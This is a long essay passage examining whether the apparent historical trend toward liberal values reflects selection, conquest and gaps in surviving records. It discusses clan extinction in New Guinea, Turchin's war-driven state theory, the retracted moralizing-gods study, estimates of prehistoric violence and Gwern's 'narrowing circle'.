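New Guinea has some of the best evidence on how often groups die out. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson compiled the evidence on clans there, and Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports their results. Depending on the people studied, between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of clans died out per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 percent. Among the Mae Enga of the highlands the figure was 18 percent. Typically, a clan died out when it lost a war to its neighbours and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans, so most of its people survived.

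Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite the same 1995 paper for an extinction rate of 10 percent every 25 years. If the median that Turchin reports held steady, half of all clans would be gone in about 95 years and only 3 in 100 would last five centuries. At a steady 10 percent, 12 in 100 would last that long. Either way, a visitor who asked the remaining clans about their history after five centuries would hear from a small minority of the original clans.

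Still, a high death rate does not by itself change values much. Suppose one clan in ten has a custom that halves its risk of extinction, from 20 percent per generation to 10, which would be a large effect for a custom. Suppose also that surviving clans of both kinds split to fill the gaps. The odds that a clan has the custom then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each generation. After two centuries, only 22 percent of clans would have the custom, and it would take more than nine centuries to reach 90 percent.

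Warfare between clans can select for certain values only if the clans also differ in those values. Turchin points out that most New Guinean warfare is between clans of a single people who share a language, and that whole peoples rarely vanish. The island still has more than a thousand languages. If the winning and losing clans held much the same values, the covariance in the Price equation is close to zero however many clans die. One commenter on his post also warns against generalising from the Enga, who have a reputation within New Guinea for being unusually quarrelsome.

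Larger groups have disappeared much faster elsewhere. Turchin contrasts mountains and dense forest, where many small languages persist, with open country such as the Eurasian steppe, where Iranian-speaking peoples, then Turkic and Mongolic nomads, and later Russians each spread across thousands of kilometres. Zhang and Mace give estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 languages worldwide before the spread of farming, compared with about 6,000 today. If those estimates are roughly right, the number of languages has fallen by at least half, and the total lost is greater than the net fall because new languages have formed since.

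Genetics may eventually give better estimates of how often prehistoric groups died out. *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups* examines a sharp narrowing in male lines of descent after farming began, and suggests using the depth of those family trees to measure the rate of group extinction. Where men stay in their father's clan, destroying a clan can remove a whole family of Y chromosomes. But war between clans that trace descent through mothers might leave hardly any mark on the Y chromosome, so the method could miss it. The method also gives no information about what the vanished clans believed.

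### Warfare and the growth of states

Turchin thinks large states grew mainly because of warfare. In his theory, societies with institutions that hold many people together defeat and absorb societies without them. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) presents a model of cultural evolution built to predict where and when the largest societies would appear.

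New Guinea looks like a counterexample to Turchin's theory. It has had farming for almost as long as the Fertile Crescent, and one estimate attributes 35 percent of deaths among Mae Enga men to war, yet no states arose there. Turchin answers that the terrain kept the fighting small, so clans destroyed other clans but no people could conquer its neighbours and impose its institutions on them. A commenter on his post suggests instead that states usually arise in imitation of a neighbouring state, and New Guinea had none to copy. The commenter also notes that rulers can tax stored grain more easily than root crops. New Guinea does not refute Turchin's theory, but it offers little support, because these other explanations also fit the facts.

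Broader comparisons support a role for war. In a 2020 paper with Thomas Currie and others, Turchin examined the largest societies in Africa, Europe and Asia over 3,000 years. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where warfare was more intense, using closeness to the steppe as a proxy for warfare. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) tested 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best combination was rising farm productivity and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

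These findings are less independent than they seem. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them use the same database, Seshat. If the historians who supplied Seshat's data shared an assumption about early states, that assumption would be built into all six studies.

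Survivorship bias may also explain part of the apparent growth of complexity. Biologists call a trend "driven" when a pervasive force pushes a trait in one direction. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* classifies the growth of social complexity as driven because increases have outnumbered decreases. In the coin example, though, the three survivors had seven rises and two falls without any such force. A count of rises and falls is good evidence only if it includes the societies that shrank and vanished. Historians and archaeologists know of many that shrank, which helps, but they are bound to have missed others.

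Complexity is a matter of population, levels of government and central authority, so a society can become much more complex while treating people worse.

### Which values conquest favours

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas argues that for much of the past conquest favoured illiberal societies. He follows the anthropologist Christopher Boehm and Turchin. On this account, nomadic foragers were fairly equal among themselves, at least the men, and often ferocious towards outsiders. When farming began around 10,000 years ago, its surpluses could feed soldiers, officials and weapon-makers. It also supported far larger populations, which need ranks. Among six historical empires that Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets studied, each tenfold increase in population came with an extra level of hierarchy. Neither small bands of foragers nor small farming societies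 could resist the army of a large farming society.

On this view, hierarchy spread because the groups that adopted it could overrun those that didn't, whether or not anyone preferred it or thought it just. Most people may have been worse off under it. Cofnas suggests that the average early farmer probably had a harder life than a forager.

Cofnas says that farmers "quickly exterminated or absorbed" the foragers they met virtually everywhere farming arose. Zhang and Mace report more varied outcomes. In Malawi, incoming farmers of West African descent replaced the earlier population almost completely. In Scandinavia, foragers and farmers lived in the same region for up to 40 generations, perhaps a thousand years, and the foragers' remains show little or no mixing. Around the Baltic, foragers seem to have taken up farming gradually, without much immigration. In most places, local people played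 an active part in the shift to farming.

A band that takes up farming and later acquires chiefs has changed from within, while a band that farmers drive out has lost to a competitor. The Price equation separates these two kinds of change, but both leave a hierarchical farming society where foragers once lived. Evidence about ancestry can help to tell them apart, but it can't show which values a population kept. In one Himalayan region, burial rites changed markedly although the genetic line continued.

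Even on a milder version of Cofnas's story, selection seems to have worked against one part of liberalism, the equal standing of members within a group. This complicates Huemer's picture of a mostly illiberal past. If hierarchical societies won the wars, the best-known early states are not a fair sample of early societies, and they make the starting point of the trend look more illiberal than the average ancient society was. The later rise is still real, but less of it goes beyond what earlier societies had already achieved.

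Conquest would be more likely to favour cooperation within a group, since an army whose soldiers desert or whose commanders cheat one another will tend to lose. Some evidence suggests that rivalry shapes the norms of war in particular. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compared the norms of pastoral peoples on several subjects, including crime, family life and raiding, and tested which differences between groups best predicted how far cooperation extended. Differences in norms about raiding had the largest effect, about three times that of differences in cultural markers, and no other differences had a significant effect. This fits the theory that competition between groups acts most strongly on rules about fighting, but the result was not predicted in advance, because nobody knew which norms would help a group succeed.

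It's hard to see why concern for outsiders, such as sparing an enemy's children, would usually help an army win. A reputation for mercy might persuade a town to surrender, but a reputation for massacre might too.

In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Kiran Basava (2025) tested the relation between social complexity and mercy using descriptions of warfare in 73 societies. She scored each society from 1 to 8 by how many kinds of enemy its warriors tended to kill, counting males and females separately as infants, children, younger adults and older adults. Thirty-three societies at least sometimes reached the top score, meaning they killed people of every age and both sexes. Thirteen sometimes killed only the men who fought.

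Larger and more centralised societies were about as merciful as small ones. The estimated effect of complexity was −0.13 on the eight-point scale, where a higher score means that a society killed more kinds of people (95 percent interval −0.83 to 0.58). Societies that expanded by conquest scored about one point higher, but the interval of −0.21 to 2.20 includes zero. If conquest had strongly selected for concern about outsiders, the expanding societies should have scored lower, and there is no sign of that.

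Basava notes that the sample was not random, that most of the descriptions come from ethnographies, and that the study leaves out wars between nation-states from the First World War onwards. The study also measures what warriors did, not what their societies thought right. The intervals are wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction, so the study is evidence against a strong link between conquest and mercy but does not rule out a modest one.

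The Mae Enga show that severe competition and moral restraint can coexist. They lost nearly a fifth of their clans each generation, but Basava notes that their rules of war protected women, children, the wounded, refugees and members of uninvolved clans. These protections relied on cultural familiarity and were part of a system of exchange and compensation between clans that depended on one another even as they fought.

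Conquest can widen the moral circle without making anyone care more about outsiders. Suppose ten societies of a million people each care only about their own members. If they merge into two societies of five million, and the conquered become full members, everyone's circle grows fivefold. This could explain part of Lecky's sequence from family to class to nation. It can't explain concern for foreigners or animals, since they remain outside the merged society. Conquerors have also often kept the conquered as slaves or inferiors, and in those cases the merger didn't widen the circle.

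Cofnas argues that societies have converged much further on treating their own members as equals than on treating foreigners that way. He cites a 2017 survey in which 57 percent of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 percent thought it spent too little. Aid was then less than 1 percent of the federal budget. A long history of selection for loyalty within the group would produce this difference, but so would ordinary self-interest among voters today.

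### Changes inside societies that survived

Most of the recent liberalization happened inside societies that existed before it and still exist, which is the best reply to any explanation based on conquest. France settled the inheritance rights of foreigners within three decades. Someone born in Alabama in 1940 grew up under segregation laws and saw them end before she was thirty, though no society with different values had replaced hers. In the Price equation, these changes belong entirely to the term for change within societies.

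By Huemer's count, no country was a genuine democracy in 1800. If every country scores zero on democracy, high scorers can't outgrow low scorers, so the covariance between score and growth is zero whatever happens in war. The first democracies must have changed from within, and conquest could have helped to spread democracy only after that.

The calculation about clans supports the same conclusion. Even a custom that halved a clan's risk of destruction would need centuries to become common, and most of Huemer's dated changes fall within the last two hundred years. States may replace one another faster than clans do in some periods, but in this case the record of which countries survived does not suggest that illiberal countries vanished and left the liberal ones behind. Decolonization reversed earlier absorption, as peoples that empires had absorbed formed their own states again.

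Cofnas agrees that the recent push for liberalization came from within societies. He credits it largely to oppressed people demanding better treatment for themselves, and argues that rivalry between states slowed it, because a population that fears massacre by its neighbours is badly placed to overthrow its own rulers. If he is right, competition between societies held liberalization back for thousands of years, and the recent acceleration happened partly because that pressure eased.

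War has sometimes made societies more liberal. The Union's victory ended slavery in the American Confederacy, and Germany and Japan became democracies after 1945 under military occupation. The world might look much less liberal if those wars had gone the other way. But the outcomes of those two wars, whether liberal societies won by luck or because they were liberal, can't explain why women gained the vote in countries that nobody invaded.

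The dates of laws show that a society changed its practice within a lifetime, but not how much the people who lived through the change altered their views. Younger people with different views may have replaced them as voters and legislators. Either way the society changed from within, but only changes of mind in living adults would suggest that argument or experience had persuaded them.

Imitation is harder to separate from change within societies. A government that copies a stronger neighbour's constitution has changed without being conquered, so its change counts as internal in the Price equation, even though the neighbour's success was the reason for it. In a 2021 review, Turchin and Gavrilets listed selective imitation alongside warfare among the interactions that matter most for large-scale cultural change. If countries liberalized because liberal powers were rich and strong, they should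 turn away from liberal values when illiberal powers do better. This should happen much less if they liberalized for reasons of their own.

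## What the surviving records leave out

Historians learn about a past society mainly from the people whose words or remains survive. If people with certain values left more traces than others, the record misrepresents the values of the time, even if the society was never conquered.

The saying "history is written by the victors" implies that the winners' account is more likely to survive than the losers', and that it favors the winners. If the defenders of slavery had won every struggle, schoolbooks might now describe abolitionism as a fanaticism that sensible people overcame. Such a bias would weaken the case for P1, Huemer's premise that values have moved in a liberal direction.

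Nobody knows who coined the saying "history is written by the victors". Winston Churchill often gets the credit, and Hermann Göring said something similar at Nuremberg, but according to History News Network's *The History of "History is Written by the Victors"* neither man was the first. O'Toole (2019), in *Adage*, traces the general form to William Butler's 1889 biography of General Gordon. Describing the killing of Highlanders after the battle of Culloden, Butler wrote that the victor "writes the history and counts the dead". *Antedating Quote "history is written by the victor" (1919)*, a mailing-list thread, mentions unconfirmed uses from 1844 and 1866. In 1903 the introduction to a history of a Confederate brigade already called it an old saying.

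### When the losers write

The Confederate book counts against the saying, since it was a history by the losing side. The military historian Richard DiNardo gives several more examples in *The Falsest of Truisms*. Sparta won the Peloponnesian War, but the main accounts of it come from the Athenians Thucydides and Xenophon. After the American Civil War, most senior Union officers moved on to other work, while former Confederates wrote about the war early and often. They founded the Southern Historical Society in 1868 and began publishing its papers in 1876. Their "Lost Cause" version of events romanticised the Confederacy and portrayed Robert E. Lee as something like a saint. It later shaped popular biographies and films such as *Gone with the Wind*.

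After 1945, German generals wrote memoirs that blamed Hitler for the defeats and Himmler for the crimes. Some also wrote studies for the US Army under the supervision of Franz Halder, a former chief of the German General Staff. Historians eventually corrected the generals' story using German archives and secret recordings of captured generals saying the opposite of what they later published.

DiNardo also cites the Spanish Civil War, which English-speaking readers know largely through supporters of the defeated Republic such as George Orwell and Ernest Hemingway. Inside Spain, however, Franco's censors spent more than three decades controlling what people could publish about the war.

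DiNardo concludes that the side that writes first and most has the advantage, whether or not it won. Writing a lot takes education, spare time and a publisher, all of which the defeated Athenians, Confederates and Germans in his examples had.

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck went further in a 1988 essay on how historical methods change, arguing that the defeated gain the deeper insight. Winners can easily assume that events were bound to turn out as they did. Losers expected something else, so they have to ask why it didn't happen, and this leads them to slower and less obvious causes. Thucydides is a good example, because Athens exiled him after he failed to save the city of Amphipolis. But the German generals had just as much to explain, and they produced excuses. Koselleck himself did not think that defeat improved every history written by the losing side.

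Thucydides reports that the Athenians killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children, and he composed a debate between the two sides set before these events, but no Melian account survives. *Losers' histories*, a blog post about the saying that history is written by the victors, suggests it is closer to the truth that people who lost their lives don't write history, though some of their writings appear after their deaths. Many survivors also left no record, because they could not write or had nobody to keep what they wrote.

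### How accounts drop out

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot distinguished four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide afterwards which narratives matter.

Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci was an African-born officer who fought the French in the Haitian Revolution and refused to submit to the revolution's other generals. Henri Christophe, a rival who later became king, had him killed, then built a palace called Sans-Souci near the place where he died. Later writers mostly connected the name with Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam, and few remembered the man. Both Christophe and Sans Souci were on the winning side of the revolution, so a rule that victors are remembered and losers forgotten would miss this case.

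Disadvantages at each of Trouillot's four moments multiply. If a slave's view of slavery was half as likely as a master's to become a source, half as likely to enter an archive once it was a source, and half as likely to get through each of the other two moments, it would be one-sixteenth as likely to reach a modern reader.

Gaps in the surviving records can exaggerate a moral trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of a population is enslaved, and that all the slaves and 10 percent of the free people condemn slavery. Then 37 percent of the whole population condemns it. If only free people leave records, a historian will put the figure at 10 percent. A century after abolition, when everyone can write and everyone condemns slavery, the records show a rise from 10 to 100 percent, but the real rise was from 37 to 100. The difference comes from the change in who could record their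 views.

The correction may be smaller than this suggests, because a slave could hate being enslaved without condemning slavery. Some freed slaves in ancient Rome went on to own slaves themselves. For the American South, at least some direct testimony survives. In the 1930s the Federal Writers' Project, a government relief programme, interviewed more than 2,000 former slaves, but some seventy years had passed since emancipation, so most of them had been children under slavery.

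### Estimating how much has perished

Historians can sometimes estimate how much has been lost. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) did this for medieval tales of chivalry and heroism in six languages (English, French, Dutch, German, Irish and Icelandic), using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The researchers treated each literary work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting of it (Mike Kestemont, *How much medieval literature did we lose?*, University of Antwerp).

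The idea is that works which only just survived indicate how many did not. Let f₁ be the number of works that survive in exactly one manuscript and f₂ the number that survive in exactly two. A standard estimate of the number of lost works, f₀, is

f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂)

To see why, suppose that the expected number of surviving manuscripts is m for every work and that losses happen at random. The shares of works with zero, one and two surviving manuscripts are then e⁻ᵐ, m·e⁻ᵐ and m²·e⁻ᵐ/2. Squaring the share with one and dividing by twice the share with two gives e⁻ᵐ, which is the share with none. In reality, some works were much more popular than others, which tends to make the number of lost works higher than the formula gives, so ecologists treat the result as a minimum.

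For example, if 100 works survive, 40 of them in only one manuscript each and 20 in two, the estimate is 40²/(2 × 20), or 40 lost works. About 71 percent of the original 140 would have survived.

Hyperallergic's *Over 90% of Medieval Manuscripts Have Been Lost, Study Says* reports that nearly a third of the tales and more than 90 percent of the manuscripts are gone. The loss rate is lower for tales because a tale survives if any one of its copies does.

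The number of works that survived also depended on how evenly copies were spread across them. Suppose ten works had 100 manuscripts between them, and each manuscript had a 9 percent chance of surviving. About six works would survive if each had ten copies, but only about two would if one work had 91 copies and the other nine had one each. Kestemont and colleagues found that copies were spread more evenly in island literatures, which made those literatures more stable when manuscripts were lost.

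If moral writings were lost in the same way, popular opinions almost certainly survived while many rare ones disappeared. A society would then look more unanimous than it was. For Huemer's purposes, historians could probably trust the record on what most writers thought of slavery or torture, but they would underestimate how many dissented.

The method estimates how many works were lost but not what was in them, and it assumes that the surviving works resemble the lost ones. If a church had burned every copy of one kind of book, there would be no single surviving copies from which to estimate how many others were lost. The method also can't count stories that nobody wrote down.

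### Counting missing records as absence

Gaps in the historical record determined one prominent result about the history of morals. It concerns moralizing gods, which punish people for wronging one another and not just for neglecting sacrifices or breaking taboos. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, belief in such gods helped strangers cooperate, which allowed societies to become large and complex. If so, the belief should usually come before the growth.

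Whitehouse, François and colleagues reported the reverse in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019). They used Seshat, the historical database Turchin uses, to code 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into a complexity score between 0 and 1, and counted moralizing gods as present if a society had either a creator god who enforced morality or a broader belief in supernatural punishment, such as karma.

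Twelve regions had complexity scores from both before and after the gods appeared. On average, complexity grew more than five times faster before the gods appeared than after. In ten of the twelve regions, the gods appeared within a century of the society passing a score of 0.6, which corresponds to about a million people.

Whitehouse and colleagues considered whether people had believed in moralizing gods earlier but left no evidence. They replied that writing came before moralizing gods in nine of the twelve regions, by 400 years on average. However, much early writing consists of accounts and inventories, which would be unlikely to mention divine justice. The record of writing also has gaps. In the Kachi Plain of Pakistan, writing appears in 2500 BC but is then missing from the data until around 300 BC, the same century in which moralizing gods appear.

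Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the original article's data and computer code. Of the 801 observations in the analysis, 490 (61 percent) had "unknown" or "suspected unknown" as their entry for moralizing gods. The code changed all of these to "absent", which the original article did not mention. In the twelve key regions, only one observation from before moralizing gods first appeared was a known absence, in the Yellow River valley in China.

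A society without writing leaves no texts about punishing gods whether or not it believes in them. The lack of texts therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one and should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether the society held the belief. If it is counted as absence of the belief, the belief seems to begin only when someone who can write arrives. In Hawai'i, for example, the belief first appears in the data when Europeans arrive, although reconstructions from Polynesian ethnography suggest that people believed in moral punishment by spirits well before then.

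In six of the twelve regions, the first recorded moralizing gods came with conquerors or missionaries. Conquest also distorted the complexity scores, because the database gave conquered regions the properties of the conquering empire. Three regions went from a few thousand people to around 20 million within a century. Since the data move in steps of 100 years, the leap in complexity fell just before the gods' official date and counted as growth without them. Beheim and colleagues moved that date back and repeated the comparison over seven centuries on either side:

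| Regions | Assumed arrival of moralizing gods | When complexity grew faster |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | As recorded | Before the gods (t = −4.87) |
| All 12 | 100 years earlier | After the gods (t = 3.44) |
| 6 without conquest or mission | As recorded | No clear difference (t = −1.34) |
| 6 without conquest or mission | 100 years earlier | No clear difference (t = −0.46) |
| 6 without conquest or mission | 300 years earlier | After the gods (t = 2.71) |

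Here t measures the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Beheim and colleagues estimated from the known observations that moralizing gods emerged about 960 years before they first appear in the database. Moving that first appearance earlier by one century, the smallest shift the data allow, was enough to reverse the original finding.

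That estimate also has a weakness. Beheim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between an entry being missing and its being coded as absent, so only about a dozen of the 311 known entries can have been absences. Dropping the unknown entries therefore leaves a sample in which nearly every entry records moralizing gods, and an analysis of that sample will almost automatically find such gods likely in small societies. The reanalysis shows that these data could not settle whether moralizing gods or large societies came first, but it is much weaker evidence that the gods did.

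In an early reply, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, the original team objected that Beheim and colleagues had mishandled gods known to have spread by conquest or diffusion from already complex societies. But in 2021 the team retracted its original article. In the retraction notice (reproduced in Retraction Watch, 2021), they accepted that they should have labelled the entries "absent" or "inferred absent" in the database instead of converting unknowns during the analysis. They maintained that better data still strongly supported their conclusion. Bret Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing.

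The team then recoded the data with help from specialists. *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021) measures moralizing religion by several features, such as whether morality is the religion's main concern and whether punishment falls on the guilty person or the whole group. In the 19 regions whose societies grew past about 200,000 people, moralizing religion typically rose about 300 years later. The paper concludes that neither development caused the other, and that warfare and productive farming encouraged both. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the original main finding holds.

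The new coding treats "unknown" as missing but often uses "inferred absent". If specialists think a belief was absent at one date, the coders may assume it was absent earlier too, unless there are signs of conquest, migration or close contact with another culture. Turchin and colleagues defend this partly by noting that their data contain few declines in moralizing religion. But records improve with time, which would produce more apparent arrivals than departures even if beliefs came and went equally often.

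Some critics complained that the team had merely relabelled its missing values. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) reply that they wrote 219 pages of tables to justify the codes and mark entries as unknown where evidence is lacking, as for the Mande people of the inland Niger Delta. They infer that religion in the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BC was not mainly concerned with interpersonal morality, because no known polytheistic religion of pre-Christian Europe was. They also infer that people there expected gods to punish oath-breakers, because oath formulas across the Indo-European languages suggest an old belief of this kind.

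The inferred absences are reasoned judgments, which is an improvement on a line of code that turned unknowns into zeros, but they still extend much later evidence back over three thousand years. Turchin and colleagues reran the analysis without them and got the same overall result, which is the most reassuring check. They also dated each region's moralizing religion from the first trace of any of its features, on average about a thousand years earlier, and still found no sign that moralizing religion made societies more complex. These checks make their negative conclusion about the Big Gods hypothesis fairly credible, but do not establish when people first believed that gods cared how humans treated each other.

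### Bones, ethnographers and early violence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer estimates that violence caused 10 to 30 percent of deaths in early societies, relying on work by the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley and the economist Samuel Bowles. This estimate raises similar problems because neither the seven living societies nor the sixteen burial sites in their data are a random sample.

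Archaeologists can study only people whose bones survived, which leaves out those whose relatives cremated them or exposed their bodies to the weather. Mass graves are also easier to notice than scattered burials, and massacres are more likely to be published. At Crow Creek in South Dakota, attackers killed nearly 500 villagers around 1325, and the bones were noticed when they began eroding out of a bank. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson has argued that a list of sites that Steven Pinker used consists largely of unusually violent cases.

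An invented example shows how much gaps in the record could distort estimates of past violence. Suppose violence caused 60 percent of deaths in ten communities and 5 percent in ninety others, for an overall rate of 10.5 percent. If archaeologists are five times as likely to find and publish the violent cases, they will estimate about 25 percent. But an arrow in the stomach may leave no mark on the skeleton. If only half of all killings mark the bone, the estimate falls to about 12 percent. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows the size of either well enough to say which is larger.

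Studies of living peoples don't depend on marks left on bones, but traders, missionaries and colonial governments had already affected many of these societies by the time anthropologists studied them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Ferguson and Neil Whitehead argued in *War in the Tribal Zone* (1992) that expanding states often intensified fighting around them by bringing in new weapons, goods worth fighting over and epidemics. Ferguson has attributed much of the warfare of the Yanomami in the Amazon to competition for steel tools. Napoleon Chagnon, the anthropologist who made the Yanomami famous for violence, rejected this explanation.

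It also matters which peoples were studied. The Mae Enga, one of the most closely studied warlike societies, are settled gardeners who compete for land. For most of the human past everyone lived by foraging, often in small mobile bands, so a high death rate among gardeners is weak evidence about foragers. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies and found that lone killers committed more than half. This suggests war was less important among foragers than the title of Keeley's *War Before Civilization* might lead one to expect. It doesn't show that killing was rare, because the study counted incidents and not deaths relative to population.

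Defenders of high estimates have good answers to some of these objections. Crow Creek predates Columbus by more than a century and a half, so European contact cannot explain it. Anthropologists also often arrived after colonial governments had suppressed fighting, which would make their figures too low. Burials and fieldwork have different weaknesses, yet both produce many high figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the same scholars assembled both sets of cases while looking for evidence of war.

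The defenders' best answer is that the gap between early and modern rates of violent death is large. Huemer compares early societies with Europe and the United States in the twentieth century, which leaves out much of the world's recent violence. But the worldwide estimate Pinker uses for that century, 180 million deaths from wars, genocides, purges and man-made famines, is only about 3 percent of all deaths. For early societies to have been no more violent than that, the estimate of 10 to 30 percent would have to be between three and ten times too high. Selective digging could perhaps explain a threefold error, but it would have to be extreme to explain a tenfold one. The evidence still favours a decline in violent death since the early farming societies that scholars know best, but it is a much weaker guide to the foragers who came before them.

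### Whether the gaps favour the past or the present

Missing records can make the past look better as well as worse. Butler pointed out that nobody would ever know how many died at Culloden, and the same is true of many massacres, deaths in slavery and killings of unwanted infants. Modern states count their dead, and journalists report atrocities that would once have gone unrecorded. This difference makes the present look crueller by comparison, so correcting for it would strengthen the case for moral progress.

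Other gaps make the past look less humane than it was. Slaves' objections to slavery, dissenting books that existed in only one copy, and moral beliefs in societies without writing have left fewer traces than the views of literate elites. Official documents also skew toward conflict, because courts are more likely to record quarrels than acts of kindness. Correcting for these gaps would raise the starting point of the trend and make the later rise smaller.

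Gaps in the record create the most uncertainty about the millennia before writing, and about the opinions of illiterate people long after writing was invented. More recent laws are well documented. We know that Britain's Parliament voted to abolish slavery in its colonies in 1833, and that women could not vote in most countries in 1900. The gaps therefore weaken the claim that values have been liberalizing for thousands of years much more than the claim that they have done so since about 1800.

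## Counting inclusions and leaving out exclusions

Even with a complete record of past morals, historians would have to decide which changes to count. Lecky's sequence, which runs from the family to the animal world, names only beings that entered the moral circle. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that many others left it and that modern readers systematically overlook them.

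People use their present beliefs to decide which beings matter. They count it as progress when slaves or foreigners gain moral standing. When a god or an ancestor loses standing, they conclude that it never existed or never had a claim on anyone, so they don't count a loss. Someone who counts this way will find an expanding moral circle whatever happened, so the argument that the circle has expanded assumes its own conclusion.

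Suppose that ten kinds of being enter the moral circle over some period and ten leave it. A historian who notices nine of the entries and two of the departures will report that 82 percent of the changes were inclusions, when the true figure is 50 percent. If fifteen had entered and five had left, a historian who noticed the same proportions of each would report 93 percent, when the true figure is 75 percent. The reported figures differ by 11 percentage points and the true ones by 25, so more than half of the difference between a balanced history and an expanding one is lost.

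Gwern also claims that modern ethics excludes as many beings as it includes. We can't establish that just by showing that people count inclusions and leave out exclusions, so the claim depends on the cases he cites.

### Who left the circle

Gwern's largest case is the gods. Greek cities owed them sacrifices, temples and obedience, and consulted oracles on matters of state. Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road and reported his complaint of neglect to the Athenians, who put it right. In Iceland today, construction goes ahead even when people object on behalf of elves, and Gwern thinks most Western believers give their own gods little more than lip service. Surviving temples, dedications and stories are very good evidence of what ancient people gave, but the evidence for a worldwide decline is much weaker. Most of his modern examples are Western, and hundreds of millions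 of people elsewhere still fast, pray and make offerings.

The dead once received food, rituals and a lasting say over property. In ancient Israel, some families fitted tubes at burial sites to give dead relatives food and water. Greek and Roman households valued land partly because their ancestors' tombs were on it. In 1379 Bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, mainly so that people would pray for his soul, and he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reported that it had one chaplain and no clerks, and that the prayers for Wykeham had fallen to two a year.

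Much of this evidence describes how the living were supposed to treat the dead. Egyptian papyri from about 1100 BC record the trials of men who robbed royal tombs, so even then not everyone respected the dead. Gwern's remark that people burned mummies as fuel may come from a joke by Mark Twain, although painters did use a brown pigment made from ground mummies. Some duties to the dead have also returned. Since 1990, American law has required federally funded museums to return Native American remains to tribes with a valid claim to them.

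Gwern admits that the evidence about descendants is shaky. Where a lineage owned land, its living members held it in trust for the unborn as well as the dead. He contrasts this with modern debt, the depletion of resources and birth rates too low to replace the population. Low birth rates are a poor measure of concern for descendants, because parents with fewer children may do more for each one. He also says that future people have no explicit advocates, which is out of date because Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016.

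Infants belong among the inclusions, since killing a newborn is now a serious crime almost everywhere. Rome's Twelve Tables required fathers to kill a badly deformed son at once, and some ancient parents abandoned healthy babies. Nobody knows how common abandonment was. Gwern cites Mark Golden, who thought that Athenians might have abandoned as many as 20 percent of newborn girls, and Donald Engels, who argued that a rate that high was demographically impossible. Fetuses have gained and lost protection over time. Gwern says that early Christians seem to have permitted abortion, but the Didache, a Christian manual from around AD 100, forbids it.

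Gwern compares past floggings, where spectators could at least count the lashes, with American prisons. He cites a Justice Department estimate of 216,000 victims of sexual abuse in detention in 2008, and a writer's figure of at least 50,000 men in solitary confinement on any day. These numbers are old, and no comparable count exists for an eighteenth-century jail, so they are evidence of a grave wrong but not of a trend. His history of judicial torture is better evidence against steady improvement. Parts of northern Europe used little torture before Roman rule, a great deal under it, and little again afterwards. Centralizing states brought torture back when they revived Roman law, and later abandoned the practice.

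Some animals lost the protection of being sacred, and many more came to be factory farmed. Gwern also mentions medieval courts that tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them. Such trials took place, but they are odd evidence of concern for animals, because courts also had pigs executed. The philosopher Rafael Ruiz points out in *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026) that a being can matter morally without being capable of wrongdoing. Ending the trials corrected a mistake about who can be guilty.

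### Changes of belief and changes of values

The obvious reply is that people stopped honouring the gods because they stopped believing in them. Gwern quotes the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who makes a similar point about witches. Lewis says that people no longer execute witches because they think there are none. If they believed that some of their neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using his powers to kill, they would still want those neighbours executed. He compares this to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks his house has no mice, which doesn't make him humane.

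One way to tell a change of belief from a change of values is to imagine that people today held the older belief. If they would then act as their ancestors did, their values have not changed. If Athenians today were convinced that Pan had helped them in battle and resented their neglect, they would presumably build him a shrine. So the exclusion of the gods is not evidence against the expanding circle, at least where people have stopped believing in them.

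Professed believers are harder to classify. In the Acts of the Apostles, Ananias and Sapphira fall dead after withholding part of the proceeds of a property sale from the early church, yet Gwern knows of no Christian society that has made this a crime. This doesn't show whether most Christians don't quite believe the story, in which case Lewis's explanation covers them too, or believe it and have decided that God asks less of them.

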